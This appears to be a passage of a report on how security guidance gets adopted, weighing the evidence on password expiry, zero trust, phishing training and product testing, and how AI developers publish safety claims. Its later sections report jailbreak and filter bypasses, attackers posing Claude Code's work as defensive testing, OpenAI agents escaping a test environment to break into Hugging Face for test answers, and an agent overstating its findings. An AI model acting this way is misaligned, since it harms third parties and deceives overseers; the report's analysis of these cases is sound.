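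The appendix to NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* is open about this. It says "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose" and calls its method a very rough rule of thumb. For want of anything better, it starts from Claude Shannon's estimates of how predictable ordinary English is. It measures strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character counts for 4 bits and the next seven for 2 each. A rule requiring capitals and symbols adds 6 bits, and checking the password against a dictionary adds up to 6 more. An eight-character password that meets both rules therefore gets:

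4 + (7 × 2) + 6 + 6 = 30 bits

NIST predicted that people would get round password rules by putting a capital letter at the start and punctuation at the end, or by replacing "s" with "$".

The appendix to Burr's document contains no 90-day rule for changing passwords, and in its worked examples people change their passwords every two years or every ten. Many press accounts, including *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017), nevertheless say that the document told people to change them every 90 days.

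NIST's arithmetic gives little support for making passwords expire every 90 days. In the two-year example, the system locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses, so an attacker gets at most 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses. NIST wanted the chance of success over the password's lifetime to be below 1 in 16,384 (2^14). For a 30-bit password, that allows 2^30 ÷ 2^14 = 65,536 guesses. At six a day, an attacker would need about 30 years to make that many.

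This calculation covers only password guessing at the login page. It doesn't cover passwords that have already been stolen, which were the original reason for expiry, and NIST had no data on that case.

### From advice to audit

The 90-day rule entered the payment card industry that December, in Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), the first version of PCI DSS. Visa can't have taken the number from NIST's appendix, so it probably came from existing practice, such as the defence control.

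Auditors and software companies then came to depend on the rule in their work. Auditors checked it by looking at the settings on a sample of systems, according to an audit firm's guide, *PCI Requirement 8.2.4* (Bartels, 2017). Software companies built it into their products. According to Oracle's *PCI Compliance Password Requirements*, if a company sets passwords to expire after 120 days, its NetSuite software changes this to 90 for anyone who can view unencrypted card numbers. In 2016, the card industry's standards council told small shops in *Payment Data Security Essential Strong Passwords* to treat passwords like a toothbrush and get new ones every three months.

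The early advice on password expiry came from government bodies with no product to sell, and in 2004 NIST was more open about its lack of data than most vendors are. The rule survived largely because it sounded sensible and auditors could check it quickly. Removing vendors from the drafting of AI guidance would therefore not be enough to keep out untested rules.

### The study of expired passwords

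Some evidence against expiry existed before NIST wrote its guidance. In 1999 Anne Adams and Angela Sasse reported that half of the people who answered their questionnaire used passwords with a common element, and that some just changed "name1" to "name2". The telecoms company BT had requested the research because the cost of password problems at its help desk was tripling every year, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by researchers at University College London. But with only 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews, the study couldn't show how easily an attacker could exploit the habit.

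*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) measured the security of password expiry directly. The researchers' university, UNC Chapel Hill, made staff and students change their passwords every three months. It gave the researchers 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the scrambled form in which computers store them. The researchers spent months trying to crack them and recovered 31,075.

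They then simulated an attacker who knows one of a user's old passwords and wants a later one. Their program made small changes to the old password, such as replacing "1" with "2" or moving the digits to the front. It learned which changes to try first from four fifths of the accounts, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

If the thief could make unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen file, the program found the later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. If a login page allowed only a few attempts, the program found it for 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average.

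These percentages cover the 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had cracked a usable old password. If the program had failed on all the other accounts, the rates would fall to about 31% and 13%, which is still bad for a rule meant to lock thieves out. The study may also understate the problem, because the target was often a password from several changes later, which is probably harder to guess than the next one.

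Stronger passwords didn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into five groups by estimated password strength. The program succeeded on 54% of the weakest group and 22% of the next, but on 40% of the strongest. The researchers suggest that people who have worked hard to invent a good password may be reluctant to do it again.

Expiry did stop the attack in most accounts, but it doesn't stop a thief who acts immediately, and it takes up everyone's time. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable university without expiry, so they couldn't tell whether the rule also made people choose weaker passwords to begin with. They also didn't count actual break-ins. They showed that the "totally independent" condition from 1985 was false for a large share of users, and they suggested dropping expiry, perhaps in exchange for requiring much longer passwords.

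### How the correction came

British government guidance moved away from the old password policies in 2015. NIST followed in June 2017, rewriting its guidelines to say that systems "should not" require periodic password changes. It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and often just increase a number in the old one. Burr, by then retired, told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret."

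NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are firmer, saying that systems "shall not" require periodic password changes but must force a change if there is evidence that the password is compromised. They also ban rules about mixing character types, and require at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

The correction came seven years after the study and 32 years after the federal standard, and audits took even longer to change. Six months after NIST changed its advice, Bartels was still describing 90-day password expiry as best practice.

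The payment card rule has since narrowed. In the current version, which took full effect in 2025, the 90-day limit applies only where a password is the sole means of proving identity. The PCI Security Standards Council explains on its website that even then a company can avoid the limit by continuously analysing the security of accounts and adjusting access in real time. The stated aim, reproduced in WithPCI's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor*, is to prevent anyone from using an undetected stolen password indefinitely, which was also Brand and Makey's aim in 1985.

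The council has a reasonable defence of its caution. In *Can organizations use alternative password management methods to meet PCI DSS Requirement*, it warns that a company that drops periodic password changes and does nothing else would not meet the intent of NIST's guidance either. Under that guidance, dropping expiry is meant to be combined with other measures, including blocking common passwords and limiting the number of guesses.

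### Zero trust, from a report to a mandate

Older networks check people and computers when they enter, then let them reach most of the systems inside. If an attacker infects a recruiter's laptop at a hospital with such a network, the laptop may be able to connect to the payroll database, even though no recruiter needs that access.

Under zero trust, being on the internal network does not by itself give a device access to anything. Each time the laptop requests a resource, a system checks who the user is, whether the device is in good condition and whether the user needs that resource. If the checks pass, the system opens a connection to that resource only. The infected laptop could still reach the recruitment program but not payroll.

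John Kindervag of Forrester, an analyst firm that sells research and advice, popularised the term "zero trust" in two reports in autumn 2010. The idea dates back to at least 2004, when the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security managers, began arguing that companies could no longer rely on a secure perimeter. Kindervag based his case on reasoning and examples of insiders who had abused their access, not on a comparison of breach rates.

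Google was the first famous large example of zero trust. After Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009, it moved its staff to a system called BeyondCorp, in which an employee in the office gets no more access than one in a café. Google began publishing papers about BeyondCorp in 2014. They showed that a huge company could work this way, which many people had doubted, but they mostly described the design and the migration and didn't compare the number of break-ins before and after.

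In September 2016 the majority staff of a congressional committee published a report on the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel office. The attackers had used a contractor's login to get in and had taken background-check data on 21.5 million people. The report recommended that agencies move towards zero trust. The report is good evidence that attackers can do enormous damage once inside a network. But it also blamed the office for neglecting basic measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, so the case can't show how much protection zero trust would have added to those measures.

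NIST defined zero trust in SP 800-207, published in August 2020. Although there were already ten years of products and projects to learn from, NIST's subjects for future research still included how attackers would respond to zero trust and how users would cope with it.

The zero trust mandate followed the discovery in December 2020 that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software and used it to enter several US agencies. On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which gave agencies 60 days to produce a plan for adopting zero trust. In January 2022 a memorandum from the White House budget office set specific goals for them to meet by the end of September 2024. It also gave them a year to drop the older requirement for regular password changes.

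Zero trust might have limited what the attackers could reach once inside, but it would not have kept the SolarWinds update out, because the agencies installed it themselves. Officials had strong reasons to change something, and zero trust was the best-developed proposal available. None of the documents they relied on had measured its effect on breaches.

### Labels and evidence

Vendors had noticed the demand well before the mandate. After Gartner adopted the name "zero trust network access" in 2019, companies applied it to some products they had sold as a "software-defined perimeter". Sellers of firewalls, login systems and device management also described their products as zero trust, often with some justification, since the design needs parts of each. Google turned BeyondCorp into a product, and Kindervag joined the firewall company Palo Alto Networks in 2017.

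NIST calls zero trust a set of principles, not a product, so an organization can't adopt it just by buying one product. Products sold as zero trust can also have security flaws. In August 2025, researchers from the security firm AmberWolf described ways to bypass the login checks in zero trust products from Zscaler and Netskope.

Most of the figures on whether zero trust works have familiar problems. IBM's 2021 survey put the average cost of a breach at $3.28 million for organisations with mature zero trust and $5.04 million for those with none. However, IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its figures can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches. Organisations with mature programmes probably also have bigger security teams and better backups, which could explain some of the difference. In a Gartner survey published in 2024, 63% of organisations had adopted zero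 trust at least partly, but most expected it to reduce their overall risk by a quarter or less. That estimate is an opinion, though it is surprisingly modest for organisations that had already spent money on zero trust.

Some parts of zero trust have better evidence behind them. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that attackers had not successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys for logins. There was no comparison group, but the result is impressive because phishing is so common, and it has a clear explanation, which is that a key won't give a valid response to a fake website. The result supports security keys more than the rest of zero trust.

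No published study appears to have compared breaches at similar organisations with and without a full zero trust design. Such a study would be hard to run, because companies adopt zero trust over several years and in different ways.

The strongest case for zero trust is still the argument from principle, which doesn't depend on survey evidence. If a company has 1,000 computers that can all connect to each other, an attacker who controls one can try to attack the other 999. If the company divides them into 50 separate groups of 20, the attacker can reach only 19 others directly.

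But the argument for password expiry was also sound in principle, and Zhang and colleagues called its general form "unquestionably sound". It failed in practice because people chose new passwords that were related to their old ones. Zero trust similarly depends on someone setting tight permissions and keeping them tight. If a busy administrator lets every group connect to every other, the company still has the old risk after buying the products. An attacker who takes over the system that makes the access decisions could also undo much of the benefit. The principle is a reason to think zero trust should reduce risk, but it doesn't establish by how much, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

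The advice to limit what AI agents can access is as well reasoned as zero trust, and it depends on the same untested assumption about what administrators will do.

### Comparison with AI security guidance

| | Password expiry | Zero trust | AI security guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first document to mandate | About 1 year to a federal duty (1985 to 1986); 19 years to the payment card rule (2004) | 11 years (2010 to 2022) | 2 to 3 years, from OWASP's first list for language models (2023) to the US defence act (2025) and federal contract clause (2026) |
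| Evidence at adoption | Reasoning, with no data on how people replace passwords | Reasoning, Google's working example and major breaches | Demonstrated attacks and expert votes, but few tests of controls in use |
| Who gained | Auditors and managers, who got a simple rule | Analysts, consultants and sellers of network and login products | AI security vendors, cloud companies, consultants and certifiers |
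| How correction came | A university study in 2010, then NIST in 2017 and a narrower card rule in 2022 | No decisive test yet | New editions and public comments so far |

The dates in the last column are only a rough match. Neither the defence act nor the contract clause names OWASP's list, and much of what they require is ordinary security practice. Password expiry is a single setting, whereas "AI security guidance" covers hundreds of controls, some well supported and some not. Two famous cases are also a tiny sample. People remember password expiry because it annoyed them for decades, but there may be many less memorable rules that nobody tested and that work well.

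The comparison is weakest on speed of change. People's password habits change slowly, so a study of passwords from 2004 to 2009 was still good evidence when NIST rewrote its advice in 2017. AI developers replace their models far more often than that. A guardrail's test result on one model, good or bad, may be weak evidence of how it will perform on the next. A vendor whose filter fails a test can always reply that the new version has fixed the problem, and may be right. If correcting the advice took seven years from the first solid study, as it did with passwords, the models in that study would be long out of use.

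Researchers can test AI controls much more easily than password rules. Burr couldn't get real passwords, and Zhang and colleagues needed an unusual dataset and months of cracking. Anyone with access to an AI agent can build a copy of it with fake data and attack it thousands of times in a day. NIST's testers did something similar when they wrote new attacks for an agent. Evidence on AI controls could therefore be available before the rules are settled, if the people writing them wait for it or ask for it.

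Some of the advice should also stay useful longer than the rest. A filter trained on this year's attacks will probably need replacing soon, but a limit on what an agent can do still works when the model changes, as long as software outside the model enforces it.

The council is working on version 5.0 of the payment card standard, which should address AI systems, according to Tevora's *Preparing for PCI DSS v5.0*, a post by a consultancy that sells help with compliance. Almost nothing else about the new version is public. The council took 12 years after the university study to narrow its 90-day rule, so if version 5.0 requires a particular kind of AI filter, that requirement could stay in force long after attackers have learned to get past it.

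## What independent tests of security products and controls found

A hospital can rarely tell whether an AI filter works, before or after buying it. Buyers of older security products have the same problem. When independent researchers tested some of the most widely used controls, they sometimes found much smaller benefits than vendors advertise. Comparative testing of AI security products has barely started.

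### Why buyers can't judge what they buy

In 2001 the Cambridge professor Ross Anderson explained the problem in *Why Information Security is Hard*, using a used-car example based on the economist George Akerlof's work. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Sellers can tell them apart, but buyers can't. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would pay $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only lemons stay on the market, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. A company that has spent years on a good AI filter is in the same position as the seller of a good car if buyers can't tell its filter from a cheap one.

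The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objected that sellers of security know as little as buyers do, which makes the security market a "Market for Silver Bullets". It cited a Forrester study in which nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective, however many incidents it had suffered. Forcing vendors to disclose test results would help if they know their products' weaknesses, but if they don't, somebody has to run the tests first. The second case is often closer for prompt injection filters, because a vendor that has tried only a fixed list of attacks doesn't know how its filter would do against new ones.

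It matters who pays for outside evaluations of security products. Under the Orange Book, an early US scheme, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, and Anderson argued that this encourages vendors to shop around for the easiest one. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria cases and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, but the incentive he described exists wherever vendors choose and pay their own evaluators.

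### Claims that no observation can refute

If the hospital installs the filter and sees no breach for a year, the filter may have stopped some attacks, but attackers may also have ignored the hospital or got in unnoticed. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, adds that a breach may simply not have happened yet. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but that doesn't show the password was good.

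Herley showed that this uncertainty favours adding controls over removing them. A single breach refutes the claim that a filter is enough, so new attacks can always justify another control. Refuting the claim that a filter is necessary would require finding a hospital that is secure without one. Nobody can observe that, because being secure includes not being breached in future, so even years without a breach can't show that an old control is unnecessary.

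Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, extend the argument to claims of the form "X improves security". Such a claim is circular if "security" means meeting a stated rule, and no observation can contradict it if "security" means avoiding future harm. They conclude that people can always argue for adding a measure but never for dropping one.

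That slightly overstates what happens, since NIST did drop password expiry after researchers tested the assumption behind it, although this took decades. Herley and van Oorschot recommend making claims about outcomes instead, because these can turn out to be false. For example, a vendor could claim that hospitals with its filter will interview fewer applicants with manipulated CVs over the next year than similar hospitals without it.

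### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

Phishing training is one of the few common controls that researchers have tested in this way. Companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a short lesson. US health officials recommend monthly exercises to medium and large healthcare organisations, and many employers run them to satisfy regulators or insurers.

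Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. The health system randomly assigned staff to five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent them eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails in 2023. Four groups saw a lesson if they clicked. The lessons were either static pages or interactive exercises, and either general or about the email that had fooled them. The control group saw only an error page.

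Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with just over 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference is too large to be chance, but the choice of email mattered far more:

| Subject of the fake email | Control group that clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
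| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The effect was small partly because few people learned anything from the lesson. Only those who clicked saw it, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed 24% of them. The 1.7 points therefore measure what an employer gains by running the programme, which may be less than a person gains by studying the material.

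People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who left theirs unfinished. Those who finished may just have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a static lesson brought no such benefit, which is some evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Staff also took a required annual course with material from KnowBe4, which sells security training. Those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This part of the study had no untrained group, so it could not have detected a benefit that lasts all year.

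The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords or how quickly staff reported the emails. But other trials had fairly similar results. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) ran a 15-month experiment at a large company, using an optional lesson from a specialised training firm. In the trained group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group. Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm and stated their conclusion in the title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

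### Why vendors' figures look so different

KnowBe4 (2026) reports that 33.2% of employees click on simulated phishing emails before any training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year. The figures come from 42 million emails sent to 14.8 million people. KnowBe4's announcement gives the fall as 79%, but a fall from 33.2% to 4.2% is 87%. KnowBe4 (2025) reported a fall of 86%.

These are before-and-after figures, and the announcement mentions no untrained group for comparison. At UC San Diego Health, 30.8% of all recipients clicked on the vacation email and 1.8% clicked on one about an Outlook password. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could have reported a 94% fall in clicks without training anyone. Employees may also learn to recognise the company's tests, and customers who stay with a vendor for a year may take security more seriously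 than those who leave. These problems remain however large the sample is. Random assignment largely removes them because both groups get the same emails in the same months.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), an academic study of more than 1,300 employees, has the same problem. It reports a 52% reduction within six to eight months, but all the employees took part in the programme, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The study also reports that about 70% of those who fell for one email didn't repeat the mistake. The training may not be the reason, because at UC San Diego Health more than half of those who clicked once never clicked again, and that figure includes the control group.

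An employer can't tell whether phishing training works by comparing trained and untrained staff in its own records, because staff get the lesson only if they click on a simulated phishing email. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 rounds of these emails. Of those who clicked on one email and saw the lesson, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Much of the 11-point gap, and perhaps most of it, therefore arose because some people click more than others.

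### The vendors' reply

Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 responded to the San Diego study in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*. He called such studies "limited, sub-optimal" and said they never run training the way his company recommends. KnowBe4 advises training and tests at least once a month. Staff in the San Diego study received emails about once a month, but most got a lesson only if they clicked, so a more intensive programme could do better. KnowBe4 has enough customers to test this by randomly delaying training for some of them.

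Grimes also said that four in ten companies have a data breach each year, while less than 3% of KnowBe4's customers have had one while they were customers. The two figures probably count breaches differently, since a training company has no sure way of learning about its customers' breaches. Training that produced so large a difference would be among the most effective security measures ever found. He added that about 90% of the audience at a conference talk raised their hands to say that training works, which measures their opinion rather than the training's effect. Grimes acknowledged his bias.

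His best point is that no control is perfect and technical defences let some emails through. Preventing 17 clicks in every 1,000 emails could be worthwhile if training cost almost nothing. Ho and colleagues doubt that it costs so little, given the staff time it takes, and suggest spending the money on hardware security keys and password managers. UC San Diego Health has kept its training and added in-person sessions for some departments, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). The trial didn't test these sessions, so they could work better.

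Another vendor used the trial to advertise. Phished's *Traditional phishing training doesn't work* says ordinary simulations "have no impact" and promotes a more "holistic" approach. The trial found a small impact and didn't test the approach Phished sells.

### What insurers' data show about other controls

Trials like these are rare, so for most controls the best evidence comes from comparing companies that have them with companies that don't. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Woods and Seymour both had positions at Coalition, a cyber insurer whose claims data are part of the review.

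They accepted only studies of real systems that real attackers could reach. An earlier study of Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that some government contracts require, shows why. Its researchers picked 200 known software flaws at random and found that 137 affected their four imaginary companies. The scheme's controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. But the researchers assumed that companies install updates on time, and attackers don't choose flaws at random but use only about 5% of known flaws, presumably the ones that work best.

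*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* draws on claims data from the insurers Coalition and At-Bay and the broker Marsh, along with studies by IBM, Microsoft and others. The evidence is strongest for the first two controls below:

| Control | Evidence that it helps | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (switching off or locking down what a system doesn't need) | Marsh found claims 5.58 times less likely, the largest effect of 11 controls | Studies define it in different ways |
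| Installing security updates quickly | Second-best predictor of claims in two studies with different scanning companies | Organisations that update quickly may be careful in other ways |
| Multi-factor authentication | Cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99% | Had the smallest effect of Marsh's 11 controls |
| Moving email to the cloud | Coalition and At-Bay both found fewer claims | IBM found costlier breaches after cloud migration |
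| Staff training | Middling effect on claims in Marsh's data; second-largest saving in IBM's | Randomised phishing trials found little or no benefit |

Some of these findings may not actually conflict. Moving to the cloud could make breaches rarer but more expensive, in which case the insurers and IBM are both right. Multi-factor authentication can protect an account very well but do less for a company that leaves it off a few old accounts, because an attacker needs only one. Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers, or that the result is a fluke of a simple statistical test.

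The conflict over training matters more. A company that trains its staff probably also has a bigger security budget, and comparisons like Marsh's can't separate the effects of the two. In an example from the review, ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of cases, against 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore locked files, so it was probably a sign of a well-run company rather than the reason fewer victims paid. Where a trial and such a comparison disagree, the trial deserves more weight.

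Woods and Seymour found no evidence strong enough to recommend a particular security product. They find this somewhat reassuring, since studies by companies with something to sell favoured routine maintenance. It is reassuring, but insurers mostly scan clients' systems from outside, where they can see open ports and old software but not how well staff manage permissions. This may partly explain why hardening and updates rank highest. None of the controls the review ranks is a safeguard for AI systems themselves.

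### Who may test a security product

Some vendors restrict what others can publish about their products. Ho and colleagues couldn't print examples of the training material because the health system's contract with Proofpoint, the supplier, prevented it. Network Associates, which later renamed itself McAfee, once told customers in its software licence not to publish reviews without its permission. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a court found the clause deceptive.

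NSS Labs, a US company that tested security products, had a longer dispute with CrowdStrike, which hired it in 2016 to privately test Falcon, a product that protects computers against malware. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*, CrowdStrike ended the deal over the quality of the tests, which had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS then obtained Falcon through a reseller and tested it for a public review. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reported that CrowdStrike asked a court to stop publication and lost. NSS published the review the same month, with poor results for Falcon.

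In September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testing labs. AMTSO had adopted a standard for running tests that May. NSS claimed the vendors were using the standard to boycott labs they disliked. It also claimed they used licence agreements to restrict comparative tests, according to The Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices*.

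In 2019 NSS settled with CrowdStrike, retracted the Falcon results, which it admitted were incomplete, and apologised, the technology news site TechTarget reported. That August a judge dismissed the antitrust claims, partly because NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. The law firm Schwabe explains in *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that the judge considered the standard pro-competitive on its face, although vendors outnumber testers in AMTSO. NSS could have amended its complaint but dropped the case in December. NSS Labs (2019) still maintained that it had found evidence of vendors conspiring to avoid independent tests. The company closed in 2020.

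Both sides probably had a point. A bad test can cost a vendor sales, so vendors have good reason to want advance notice and a chance to correct mistakes. But a lab that needs vendors' cooperation has reason not to offend them. The ruling didn't settle whether vendors had boycotted NSS, and the retraction left buyers without a reliable public result from that test.

### MITRE's unranked results

MITRE, the non-profit behind ATLAS, began its ATT&CK Evaluations in 2018. Its testers copy the methods of a known hacking group step by step and record what each product detects. Vendors pay to take part. MITRE publishes detailed results but doesn't score or rank the products, because buyers have different needs.

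Vendors supplied the rankings themselves. After MITRE's 2023 test, CrowdStrike, Cynet and Palo Alto Networks all advertised results of 100%, though not always for the same measure. A buyer who saw only the advertisements would have learned almost nothing about which product was better. A product that raises alarms about everything can also detect every step of an attack more easily. MITRE added harmless activity to its 2024 test to see which products raised false alarms.

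In 2025 Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the test, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products and customers. This is plausible, since preparing for the test takes engineers a lot of time, but a company that expected a poor result could say the same. The number of participants fell from 19 in 2024 to 11. CrowdStrike returned after missing the 2024 round, so a withdrawal need not be permanent. Until the three return, buyers can't use the test to compare these vendors, which are among the largest, with the rest.

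### The first comparative tests of AI security products

Testing labs have started to evaluate AI security products. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios in three areas: what goes into a model, what comes out, and the documents it retrieves. SecureIQLab maps the scenarios to OWASP's LLM list and MITRE's ATLAS. For the CV-scoring program, an input test could check whether a product catches the hidden instruction, and an output test could check whether it stops the model from revealing another applicant's details.

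SecureIQLab calls the method "non-commissioned", which should mean that no vendor ordered the test. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but another could remain if the lab sells private tests or marketing rights to the same vendors. The method also complies with AMTSO's standard, which governs how a lab treats vendors and discloses its plans, but a lab can meet that standard and still use easy attacks. SecureIQLab presents the method without product scores, so the method can't yet help buyers choose between filters.

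In research on bypassing guardrails that NIST cites, William Hackett and colleagues tested six systems for detecting malicious prompts, including products from Microsoft and Meta. They disguised the prompts, for example by hiding text inside emoji, and some disguises got past some of the filters every time. One of Hackett's co-authors was Peter Garraghan of Mindgard, which sells AI security testing and benefits when filters look weak. But anyone with access to the filters can repeat the attacks, so the result is much easier to check than a vendor's claim about its own customers.

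A lab that wants to test AI filters properly will have to keep changing its attacks. It could announce only the types of attack in advance, much as ACT proposed for the US government's secret benchmarks. Publishing the exact prompts afterwards would let vendors and buyers check whether the test was fair. Fairness was part of CrowdStrike's dispute with NSS. The lab should also run ordinary CVs through each filter, because a filter could block every attack simply by rejecting every CV.

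## How AI developers' safety claims are published and checked

A hospital can hire someone to test an AI filter by attacking it before buying it, but it can't send anyone to inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic trained the underlying model, so it depends largely on what those companies publish. In 2026 both companies began showing outside evaluators much more, but kept rights over what the evaluators could make public.

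### What developers publish and what only they can see

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's card for two current models. It covers OpenAI's internal use of them, the help they could give with biological or cyber attacks, and how well they resist jailbreaks. Developers also publish threat reports, and safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the overall danger from its models is low.

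Like the Databricks white paper, these documents are grey literature in which the company selling the product decides what to include. This has also been true of findings from outside tests. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

Only the developer can see the training process, unreleased versions of a model and how its own staff use them, and some of the worst problems start there. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues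 in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development.

A developer could have reason to play down a risk in its reports to avoid alarming customers and regulators. It could also have reason to exaggerate the risk, since that can make a model look powerful and help to sell AI for defence.

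A true statement can also give readers the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than two, but "about two" would have told readers more. In Anthropic's defence, the company also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

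### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic published the threat report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign.

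The report described the attack phase by phase but contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could have looked for in their own logs. Anthropic also didn't name the victims or show how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure.

The percentage of an attack that is automated depends on what counts as a unit of work. If a person picks a target and an ordinary scanning program sends it 999 probes, the attack is 99.9% automated by number of actions, even though no AI is involved. The share of working hours saved would be more informative but much harder to estimate.

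Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, objected to the missing indicators. He expected existing defences to catch most of the attack anyway, because the group had relied on open-source tools. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Tentler's objection is weaker than Beaumont's, since a well-funded group may have tried harder.

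Anthropic corrected its blog post about the campaign the day after publication, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original had overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may therefore have seen the missing evidence. It does not appear to have published the indicators.

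On 16 December, 33 days after the report came out, NIST cited it in its draft Cyber AI Profile. That left little time for anyone to confirm the report independently, and without the indicators few people could have tried.

The report was probably right in its main point, that attackers can hand much of their work to an AI agent. Anthropic included some unflattering details, such as Claude claiming to have found logins that didn't work. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that agents can attack a real company without anyone telling them to. But the break-in doesn't support the 80% to 90% figure for 2025, for which the only evidence is still Anthropic's own account.

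### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers can let outsiders check such claims by showing them the private evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and EconoTimes reported that the team had six people (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

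OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements for four organisations. The terms differ a good deal, even within OpenAI:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so and whether this affected important findings |
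| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

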